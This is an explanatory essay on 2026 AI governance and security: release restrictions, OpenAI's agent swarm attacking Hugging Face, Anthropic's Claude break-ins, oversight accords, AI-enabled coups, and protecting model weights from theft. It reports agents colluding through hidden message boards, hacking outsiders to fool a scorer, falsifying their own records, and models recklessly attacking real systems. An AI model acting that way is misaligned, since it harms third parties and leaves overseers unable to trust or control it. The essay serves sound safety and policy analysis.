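OpenAI avoided a ban by limiting its own release. At the government's request, it first gave GPT-5.6 to only about 20 approved organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reports that Sam Altman told staff the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". When the limits ended in July, a White House official denied having given OpenAI a "green light", saying the company had never needed permission,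 according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

The official was right about the law, but a company that had just watched a rival lose its two best products would have been reckless to refuse. The arrangement let Washington act in days, which no statute had allowed. But companies couldn't read the standard they had to meet, and officials could apply it differently to each company. Anthropic said during the dispute that any such power should rest on a transparent statutory process. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI safety, told CGTN that the government needs the power to block releases.

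All of these powers act at release. None would have prevented the most serious incident of 2026, which happened inside OpenAI.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI lost control of hundreds of AI agents during a test of their hacking skills. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI, which did not pay them.

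OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on July 7, intending each to work alone. Perhaps 30% to 40% of the tasks in the test had no permitted solution, and agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. On July 8, some of them found a way to leave messages for one another. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

About 700 of these agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They broke into its internal systems and reached private databases, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

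The agents divided up the work much as people would. One agent with a large budget sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which passed parts of them on. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own scores, because the results would help the group. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability could not have, however long it ran.

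More than 90% of the 533 agents using the message board during the main part of the attack joined in. Their written reasoning showed that they knew the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they took part anyway, partly because they tended to help their "peers". At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused.

Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, at most 6% ever used the message board. So most agents stayed isolated, as OpenAI had intended, but nearly all of those that saw the attack being organised took part. Their similar response is not surprising, since they were copies of only two models. A company that relies on separating its copies may therefore have to do it almost perfectly.

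OpenAI had an early warning on July 4, when heavy activity by agents caused an outage in an internal system. The company opened a security investigation the next day. It paused some tests, fixed the weakness it had found, wiped the messages that agents had left, and approved a restart on July 7. Agents had set up a new message board by the end of July 8.

Most of the agents stopped running early on July 12. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected external process ended their runs, since the agents do not seem to have used up their budgets. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. The agents were easy to stop because their models ran on OpenAI's computers. An agent that had copied its weights to other hardware would be much harder to stop, but Wijk and colleagues do not describe any agent doing that.

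About 95% of the agents in the test were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell, so a law that applied only to released models would not have covered them. The rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, but OpenAI had switched off its safeguards against hacking for the test.

SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the attack either. The law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, and the attack caused neither. A separate provision covers models that deceive their developers, but it has exceptions and requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Ordinary law still applies after an incident, and the Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

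**Reading the records** was almost as hard as controlling the agents. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long. Even if they averaged only 2 million, a person reading 240,000 tokens a day would need more than 40 working years to read them all. Wijk and colleagues instead spent about $400,000 to analyse them with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack.

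Sol made mistakes that took the investigators some time to catch, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators had no specific evidence that Sol had lied to them, but they could not rule it out. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. All the cases they found were small trials, apparently meant to fool the scorer and not people. But a company that checks millions of agents will have to use other agents as checkers, and it will need some reason to trust both the checkers and the records.

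By agreement with OpenAI, the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse, or whether OpenAI's fixes would work. OpenAI could redact anything that was not public, and removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. METR wants future investigations to cover root causes, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report wanted Congress to compel companies to admit investigators after serious incidents, as airlines must after a crash.

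The agents in the attack had hacking tasks, often impossible ones, and were trying to get a passing score, not power or freedom. The attack therefore doesn't show that any large group of agents will rebel. Wijk and colleagues also note that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some situations, which might explain part of the behaviour. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that developers can no longer guarantee that agents won't swarm and escape their test environments, and researchers doubt that better security alone would prevent it.

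### Anthropic's four break-ins

OpenAI disclosed its incident on July 21. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic found a fourth case in August. In all four, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left it connected.

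- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used information from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- **An internal research model** broke into accounts belonging to outsiders but stopped when it realised they were real.
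- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems after it tried to abandon its task and found that it couldn't.

At first Anthropic treated these mainly as operational failures, in which Claude had honestly believed it was in a simulation. In September Anthropic (2026) withdrew that explanation. When its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

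The incidents illustrate the danger of running many copies of a model with the same fault. Opus 4.7 took the same test four times, and all four runs attacked the same real company, although no run had information about the others. The incidents provide no evidence about conspiracies among copies, because each model acted alone and Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything.

The research model's good behaviour was partly luck. When Anthropic reran the scenario, the model usually continued the attack. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. At the lower rate, about 300 of every 1,000 copies in that situation would take such an action. Copies doing ordinary office work would rarely be in that situation, and Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely outside hacking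 tasks.

Anthropic's staff did not notice any of the break-ins at the time. They found the first three by searching 141,000 old transcripts. They later widened the search to 481 million transcripts, used an automatic filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found nothing else as serious. New monitors that can block an action immediately would reliably have caught this behaviour. But a monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

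Anthropic had no warning of any of this from its pre-release tests either. It has since hired METR to investigate all four cases, with wide access to transcripts and staff. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) separately describes a fifth incident, which the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own tests of Mythos 5. In that case, the testers had deliberately connected the model to the internet.

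### The White House accord

The White House responded to the summer's incidents with a voluntary agreement. On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. The accord calls for four layers of checks:

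1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that repairs happen.

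The accord covers the period before release, which most laws neglect. On paper, it would have applied to OpenAI's research model from the start of training. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", while Amodei called it only "a start". Enforcement is difficult because the text mentions possible future laws but creates no new duties, and each company will choose its own auditor.

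In December the companies accepted dates for these commitments. They will form the internal team, hire the auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls by December 31, and have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim" to hold the first board review by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline without anyone outside it learning whether its controls work.

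### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than the accord requires by letting outsiders work inside their companies. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

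OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

OpenAI's arrangement uses four organisations, which together are less likely than one to overlook a problem, while Anthropic's gives its main evaluator a broader view. An agreed scope would be a serious weakness if the dangerous work fell outside it, and companies often don't know in advance which work will be dangerous. OpenAI's investigators learned a great deal about the July attack because the company twice invited them back to look at more data, which an evaluator with permanent access could do without an invitation.

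Redaction matters most when the commercial secret is also the danger, as in METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic. The same problem would probably arise if an evaluator found that a new training method made models both more capable and less honest. Delay could be as harmful as redaction. If new internal models arrive every six or seven weeks, a report held back for two months may describe a model no longer in use.

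Karpf's objection that such evaluators have no government force behind them still holds. METR's staff can only publish, and a company that disliked their findings could presumably end the arrangement. But six people with broad access can ask questions that no state official can ask under SB 53. A law that required such evaluators and protected their right to report serious dangers to the government would remove much of this weakness.

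### Who controls the people in control?

Better control over AI could create a different danger. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a few people could use an obedient AI workforce to seize power, even in a democracy, because they would no longer depend on people who might refuse. Davidson and colleagues describe three risk factors.

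One risk is that AI systems could be openly loyal to an institution's leaders. Suppose a government replaces many soldiers and officials with AI systems that follow the president's orders. A human officer might refuse an order to arrest the opposition, but thousands of obedient AI copies would carry it out unless someone had trained them to refuse.

**Secret loyalty** is harder to detect. A senior employee could tamper with training so that a model appeared to serve everybody but would help one person at a critical moment. If that model then helped to train its successors, it might pass the loyalty on. The military and other agencies could deploy the system for years without knowing. Few humans would be left in AI research to notice the tampering.

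The third factor is exclusive access. A few executives or officials might have the only systems capable of planning a coup, designing weapons or breaking into military networks. Internal deployment makes this more likely, because a small group has the strongest models before anyone else knows what they can do. A developer that kept a dangerous model permanently internal would prevent others from misusing it, but would also extend this group's advantage.

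Davidson and colleagues propose remedies for each. Developers should train AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone seize power, and they should publish the rules the systems follow. Outside auditors should check the systems for hidden loyalties, and security should be tight enough that no single person can alter a model's training unnoticed. Several independent bodies should have access to powerful systems, so that a legislature, for example, could use AI as good as the president's. Developers should disclose what their models can do and how they use their computing power.

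An AI company that tried to seize power would have no army, and it would face a government with soldiers and rivals whose AI is usually only months behind. Its computers need electricity, and its data centres are easy to find. Overcoming these disadvantages would take a great deal of hacking and persuasion, and nobody has shown that AI can do that much.

This objection is weaker when applied to a head of state, who already commands an army and may lack only enough people willing to follow illegal orders. It would also weaken if one company's lead grew quickly or the armed forces came to depend on its models. The remedies also carry risks. Giving more people access to a system that can design weapons makes theft and misuse more likely, and a model that can refuse its owners' orders may also resist when they have a good reason to correct it.

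In the July attack, OpenAI's agents ignored their instructions and took assignments from one another, so plotters relying on them could not have counted on obedience. Research that gets AI systems to follow instructions reliably will make them safer, but also more useful to somebody planning a coup. Checks on the people giving the orders will therefore matter more as control over the systems improves.

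### What other firms face

Most firms have no say in these decisions but are affected by them. Access to the best models is already unequal. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* explains that, under the June order, developers and the government can together choose "trusted partners" that get a model before its release. The purpose is sensible, since power companies and banks can use the time to repair their defences. But a firm outside the group might face attackers or competitors who have had a better model for weeks.

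Firms can't easily find out how to join the White House's AI framework. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the secrecy has annoyed smaller AI developers, and that companies not invited to the August meetings did not learn what the framework contained. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it was also unclear whether any foreign government would qualify. A European bank has even less reason to assume that it will.

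Sudden withdrawal is a more familiar business risk, but the events of June showed how quickly it can happen. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 late on a Friday and did not start getting it back until July 1, almost three weeks later. Fortune (2026) reports that less powerful Claude models, including Opus 4.8, kept working. A firm that used Fable 5 to draft letters could probably have switched to Opus 4.8 over the weekend. A firm whose agents needed Fable 5 to run a complicated process might have had to stop the process or rehire the people who used to run it.

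Having a second AI supplier only partly protects a firm from losing access if the same government can restrict both suppliers for the same reasons. In June, the US government was restricting the newest models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. On June 26, about 20 organisations could use GPT-5.6, and roughly 100 companies and federal agencies had just regained access to Mythos 5, but an ordinary firm could buy neither.

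An open-weight model on the firm's own hardware is a better safeguard against withdrawal, since nobody can switch it off remotely. However, it is usually some months behind the best closed models, and the firm must maintain and secure it. A sensible compromise is to use the best model available but regularly test whether an older or open one could keep essential work going. Firms should also keep enough people who understand that work to do it themselves for a few weeks.

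Firms have no such remedy if developers keep their best models for themselves. A software company might then have to compete with its own supplier, which could run hundreds of thousands of copies of a model better than any it sold. Competition between developers makes this less likely, because a developer that withheld its best models would lose customers to one that didn't. But if safety fears or government pressure led every developer to withhold its best models, customers couldn't get them by switching developers.

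## Can the model weights be protected from theft?

A developer that withholds its best model keeps it from criminals and rivals only as long as nobody steals the weights. The weights probably take up no more than a few terabytes, and copying them leaves the originals in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) noted that at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had already leaked and could not be recovered.

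### What a thief would gain

The weights are the product of everything the developer spent on chips, data and research. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief could have avoided that expense and run such a model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens, by RAND's estimate. The thief also escapes the owner's safeguards, since nobody else can monitor the stolen copy or shut it off.

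The thief still needs to know the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), but may be able to work that out from the weights. Getting enough chips is a bigger obstacle. Suppose the owner has as many chips as OpenAI had in 2025, equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s, and the thief has 1% of that, or 11,000. OpenAI used about 44% of its chips to run models and produced some 220 million tokens a second, or about 450 per chip used. At 35 tokens a second per copy, that is enough to run 6.3 million copies. If the thief uses all 11,000 chips to run the stolen model equally efficiently, the chips produce 5 million tokens a second, enough for about 140,000 copies.

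The thief can therefore run the same model as the owner, but only one copy for every 44 the owner runs. That is enough for some purposes. At about four times human speed, the thief's 140,000 copies would do as much thinking as 600,000 people working without a break, and a criminal gang or a weapons programme might need far fewer. But they could not replace a country's workforce or keep up with the owner's research. In the usual formula for research output, someone with 1% of the researchers and 1% of the chips gets 1% of the output, however easily researchers and chips can substitute for each other. The real gap would be smaller because large teams duplicate work, but the stolen model would still soon be out of date.

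A state could obtain many more chips. China could still run about one copy of a stolen model for every 11 copies run in the US, according to the estimate Anthropic cites for tighter export controls.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights. Thieves can hack into computers, steal passwords, get around access controls, exploit the AI software, eavesdrop, break into buildings, compromise suppliers, or bribe and blackmail staff. Excellent protection against one of these does little against the others, so a company has to defend well against all of them.

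RAND also sorted attackers into five groups by their resources and defined a security level for each. A system at a given level should probably stop the matching group and all weaker ones.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Standard cloud services, secure logins and regular updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Good practice throughout the company, with weights kept only on servers |
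| SL3 | Criminal gangs, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few people with access to the weights, through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading states, which can each mount more than 100 a year | Limits on outgoing data built into the hardware; four layers |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the strongest states give top priority | A completely isolated network and secrecy rules like those for top-secret intelligence; eight layers |

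Even SL5 does not guarantee protection. RAND defines an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of these operations, and judged in 2024 that nobody could yet build one.

The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but disagreed more about each higher level. Some thought the measures for SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people can safely have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or impossible.

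A company also has to keep improving its security just to stay as well protected as it is now, because AI is making attackers more capable. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on protecting developers' internal models, reports that the typical time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. A criminal gang with good AI tools may soon be able to do what only states could do in 2024.

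### Where the developers stand

In early December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of the two leading American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. The reviews reportedly put both at or just below level 3 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*, 2026). That rating was attributed to two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, 2026). Another report puts both companies below level 3 (Mehta, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, 2026).

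These accounts all rely on the same newspaper story, but *Closing the AI Security Gap* had independently placed frontier developers at roughly SL3 earlier in the year. If that is right, they can keep out most criminals but not skilled government hackers.

Friendly attackers have also got in. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, recalls that a security start-up called Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts. Stealing the weights should be much harder, since they should have further layers of protection. But an intelligence agency has far more resources than a start-up, and might also place its own people in the company or tamper with the hardware.

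*America's Superintelligence Project* claims that Chinese spies are already inside every leading American developer, though outsiders can't easily check this. If it is true, SL3 offers little reassurance, because that level is meant to stop a disgruntled employee but not one whom a foreign state has trained and placed.

### The plan for level 5

The SL5 Task Force is a nonprofit project that brings together security staff from the leading developers, data-centre operators and government specialists. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), appeared in March 2026 and sets out 43 controls, or security requirements, in ten families. The controls are written as additions to a US government catalogue that many high-security organisations already use.

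The assumed attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, a budget of up to $1 billion, and years to carry out the operation. The main target to protect is a company close to fully automating AI research, since its best model would be worth more for making discoveries than for serving customers.

The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, mainly buildings, hardware and staff. A company can change its password rules in a week, but shielding a data centre against eavesdropping or redesigning a chip takes much longer. The aim is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding that they need it.

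Under the standard, a developer would do its most sensitive work on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, the weights would stay in even more isolated areas called weight enclaves, each in a single building. Only software that the developer had tested and cryptographically signed could run there. AI researchers would design experiments inside an enclave but run them on machines outside it, to keep untested code away from the weights.

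**Buildings** would follow the rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. They would have shielding against radio signals, no wireless devices, and double-door entrances that admit one person at a time. At least two people with the highest clearance would have to be present and would escort everyone else.

Secure **chips** would keep the weights encrypted except during calculation, so that someone who had taken over the surrounding computer still couldn't read them. Current AI chips do only part of this. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for some of their protection and that commercial designs are not intended to resist physical attacks. Chipmakers need years to add such features, so developers have to request them well in advance.

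Staff may be the hardest problem. A private company can check references and monitor sensitive work, but it cannot investigate people as thoroughly as a government can. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting could ever be good enough. They are also unsure whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned training data.

The target date for SL5 looks late by some forecasts. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its AI systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI itself. That would be one to nearly three years before SL5 is available. OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, which might leave a gap of about a year or none at all. Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which would leave plenty of time. *The Security Level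 5 Taskforce*, written by the task force's organisers, says that on the default path AI research will probably be automated before anyone reaches SL5.

### Slowing the file down

One defence relies on the size of the file. A thief who gets past every other barrier still has to move the weights out of the building, and the time that takes over a network is easy to calculate:

transfer time = size of the file in bits ÷ speed of the link in bits per second

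A 2-terabyte file contains 16 trillion bits. Sending it over a link of 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. Over a link of 1 megabit (a million bits) per second, it takes about 185 days. If the hardware cannot send data any faster, nobody can speed up the theft by taking over the software or an administrator's account.

The cap gives guards, auditors or automatic monitors time to notice a theft. Using all of a 1-megabit link would be conspicuous, because legitimate work would stop, and a thief who hid by using only 1% of it would need about 50 years. The delay also makes an undetected theft less useful, because at the rate Anthropic produced new internal models in the autumn of 2026, the stolen model might be four generations old after 185 days.

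A cap also limits what the model can do for its owner. A token is about four bytes of plain text, so a copy that writes 35 tokens a second sends out about 1,100 bits a second. The table shows how many copies could send out everything they wrote.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send 2 terabytes | Copies that could send out all their text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 890,000 |
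| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 89,000 |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 8,900 |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 890 |

A company that sells access to its model can't set a tight limit on total output. At OpenAI's 2025 output of 220 million tokens a second, the text alone would need about 7 gigabits per second, and at that speed 2 terabytes could leave in 38 minutes. Compressing the text and spreading the work over many sites would help, but not enough to allow a limit of a few megabits per second.

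An internal research model is much easier to protect because its copies can do most of their reasoning inside the enclave and send out only their conclusions. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning, combining results, or sending out a short plan for less capable models to carry out. If only 1% of what the copies write has to leave the enclave, a 10-megabit link can serve 890,000 copies.

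The same cap would make it harder for a model to copy itself out of the company, which has been a concern since the summer's break-ins. The draft standard treats misaligned AI as a kind of insider threat but does not yet include measures specific to it.

This defence would be weaker for smaller models. A thief could copy Kimi K2.6, which is about 500 gigabytes, over a 1-megabit-per-second link in 46 days. A network limit also does not stop someone from carrying out a portable drive, which is why the standard requires the guards and escorts.

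The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about limits on outgoing data. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. They may have had different uses in mind, since the arithmetic supports the first view for isolated research and the second for a public service. Anthropic already limits outgoing data through the network, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, but SL4 would require the limits to be built into the hardware.

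### What it would cost

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 study, argues that no existing site can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the strongest states. He proposes small government pilots that can run models but not train them, followed by large data centres that the government would own and run with private partners. He estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars.

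For a developer in a race, lost time probably matters more than money. Researchers could no longer try out code directly on a machine that holds the weights. Training a model across several sites might become impossible, because the enclaves could not exchange large amounts of data over a network. Thiergart and colleagues mention that encrypted drives could be sent between sites once a day, but call this speculative.

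In February 2026, Anthropic planned to explore a small imitation of a highly secure research environment. It moved the deadline for the first phase from May 15 to September 30 so that staff could work on more ordinary security improvements, according to *Previous goals*, its archive of earlier commitments. In May, the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

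By October the company had built prototype environments, mostly without the matching physical security, and was running tasks in them to measure how much they would reduce productivity. Its update did not include a figure for the reduction. The company plans to run some models in isolated environments soon, which suggests it has become more optimistic about at least part of the idea.

Competition discourages this kind of investment. Nevo points out that a developer would suffer only a fraction of the harm if a foreign state stole or tampered with its model, but would bear the whole cost of prevention. A company that slowed its research to improve security could also fall behind one that didn't. In 2025, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Nevo wants the government to pay for developing the tools now, so that companies can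 adopt them quickly if they need to, without slowing down in the meantime.

### Could a company hold out against a state?

A demanding but reasonable goal would be an 80% to 90% chance of keeping the weights for two years against a top-priority Chinese effort, which means limiting the chance of theft to between 5% and 11% a year. The overall risk is higher if several developers have equally good models, because a thief needs to steal from only one of them. If five such developers each had an independent 85% chance of keeping its weights for two years, there would be only a 44% chance that all five did.

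Attackers have often breached organisations that invested heavily in security. RAND's examples include several American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft. RAND also cites an FBI director's remarks implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. Officials told RAND's researchers that the vast majority of the most serious state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that saw no sign of theft for two years would therefore have only weak evidence that its defences had worked.

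A physical limit on outgoing data protects an AI developer's model weights much better than it protects an intelligence agency's secrets. The weights are the developer's most valuable file. They are enormous, and almost nobody needs to read them, since people can use the model without seeing them. An agency has to protect huge numbers of small documents, many of which its staff need to read. A state could still try to corrupt the people who install the limit, or tamper with the hardware before it arrives.

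If the estimates of SL3 are right, no developer could meet the two-year goal today. With government vetting, purpose-built chips and a tight data limit, a developer might eventually meet it for a model used only in isolated research. That seems much less likely for a model that serves millions of customers from dozens of data centres.

### Stealing the ideas instead

A thief who can't get the weights might steal the methods that produced them. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues consulted 20 experts for a later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), and identified 44 ways in which such methods could leak. A method may exist in code, documents, presentations and the memories of dozens of people, any of whom could give it away in a conference talk or at a party.

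Limits on outgoing data provide almost no protection against the theft of training methods. A two-page description of a new method contains perhaps 50,000 bits, which would cross the 1-megabit-per-second link in a twentieth of a second.

Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while a good stolen idea improves every model the thief trains afterwards. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a thief who gained two years' worth of methods would get about eight times as much out of the same chips. But ideas are worth little to a criminal gang that can't train a large model, so the main danger is theft of ideas by a well-equipped competitor or state.

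Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels of protection for ideas, which add to the levels for weights. The first two are mostly good practice, and the third adds measures such as formally classifying data and running a programme to detect insider threats. The main principle is compartmentalisation, in which each person knows only what they need for their own work. At the top two levels, a company might have to restrict its researchers' travel and conversations.

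Those restrictions would slow research, perhaps more than protecting the weights would, because scientists often make progress by talking to one another. They could also make outside oversight harder. METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic relied partly on interviews with staff, and an evaluator would learn much less at a company where each employee knew only a small part of the research.

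### Copying the answers and borrowing the keys

Competitors can also learn from a model without breaking into anything, by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this since at least late 2024. The agencies counted billions of tokens across millions of exchanges and thought the Chinese government was probably aware.

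The agencies call this practice the core of these companies' development strategy, which may be an exaggeration. Even 30 billion tokens would be only a thousandth of the text in a 30-trillion-token training run. A few excellent worked examples can help a lot late in training, so the practice probably saves months of work. But a company still has to build a strong model before it can use the examples well.

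Perfect security for the weights would not prevent distillation, because others can train their models on the answers the developer sells. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that companies may be able to stop direct attempts fairly easily, but that conversations bought from third parties are much harder to control. China has threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain its AI models. A developer could release fewer models or show customers less of their reasoning, but this would also make the service worse for honest customers.

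People with legitimate access can also misuse it. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling companies were using its models without permission, including Claude Mythos Preview, which it had released only to selected partners. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the contractors had access for several weeks. For about two of those weeks they could use Mythos Preview with no filter blocking dangerous biological requests.

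Nobody took the weights or customer data, and Anthropic contained the misuse within 90 minutes of learning about it. It could do so only because the model was still on its own computers. But it learned of the misuse from an outsider, so better protection for the weights would not have revealed it sooner. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also lists two accidents in March in which Anthropic exposed information about Mythos Preview and the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool.

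### How much does theft matter when the lead is short?

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download legally, are only months behind the best closed ones. A thief who steals a publicly released closed model therefore gains a head start of several months over people who wait for an open one. If the theft takes 185 days, that head start may be gone before the thief has the whole file.

But a few months can make a large difference when progress is fast. METR's time horizons double about every 3.6 months. If open-weight models followed the same trend six months behind, they would manage tasks about a third as long. When the best public models reached 27 hours, open-weight models would be at eight or nine. The lag is also normally measured between released models. A thief inside the company could take an unreleased model that is further ahead, perhaps one without safeguards.

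Security is worth more to a developer with a longer lead. Suppose, for illustration, that strict measures slow a developer's research by 10%, so that it loses 1.2 months a year to its rivals, and that a theft would wipe out its whole lead. With a six-month lead, the measures are worthwhile only if they cut the annual chance of theft by at least 20 percentage points. With a 24-month lead, a cut of 5 points is enough. A country that wants a long lead has much more reason to invest in security than one that expects rivals to catch up anyway.

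This calculation includes only the rivals. A terrorist group with a stolen model could kill people whether or not the theft changed which country was ahead. The calculation also counts every month of lead as equally valuable. Harjas argues that a superhuman automated researcher would be the worst model to have stolen, because the theft would erase the American lead just when developers needed that lead so they could slow down and make the technology safe. He concludes that the United States should not let its companies push ahead until they can resist state hackers.

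That is a strong objection to racing with SL3 security, but the danger depends on how many chips the thief has. China could immediately use a stolen automated researcher to speed up its own work. But it would progress more slowly than the United States because it has an eleventh of the computing power, so the American lead would reopen unless China kept stealing. A small group with a few thousand chips could do a lot of damage but would have little chance of winning a race.

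Requiring licences to export weights can stop a company from placing its best model in an insecure data centre abroad, but it does little else to prevent theft. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it. Like the state laws with the same threshold, the rule would not have covered most of the Claude models released in 2026.

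Since the best protection is slow and expensive, *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends starting with the internal models that would do the most harm if stolen. These include models more capable than anything on sale, versions without safeguards, and models that researchers have trained to behave badly. The essay proposes SL4 as the minimum for all of them. A company would first need a complete list of its internal models and some idea of what each can do. It may never have tested some of them for dangerous abilities, because it never meant to release them.

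## Could people still decide in time?

A limit on outgoing data may give a developer months to stop a theft, but the time is wasted if nobody notices the theft or has the authority to act. Most safeguards against fast AI have the same weakness. The decisions that people would have to make differ greatly in how long they can take:

| Time available | Typical decision | What tends to take longest |
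|---|---|---|
| Seconds to hours | How to respond to a cyberattack or a possible military attack | Finding out what happened and who ordered it |
| Days to weeks | Whether to hold back, withdraw or shut down a model | Noticing that something is wrong |
| Months to years | What a law or treaty should require | Getting enough people to agree |

### What a speed advantage is worth

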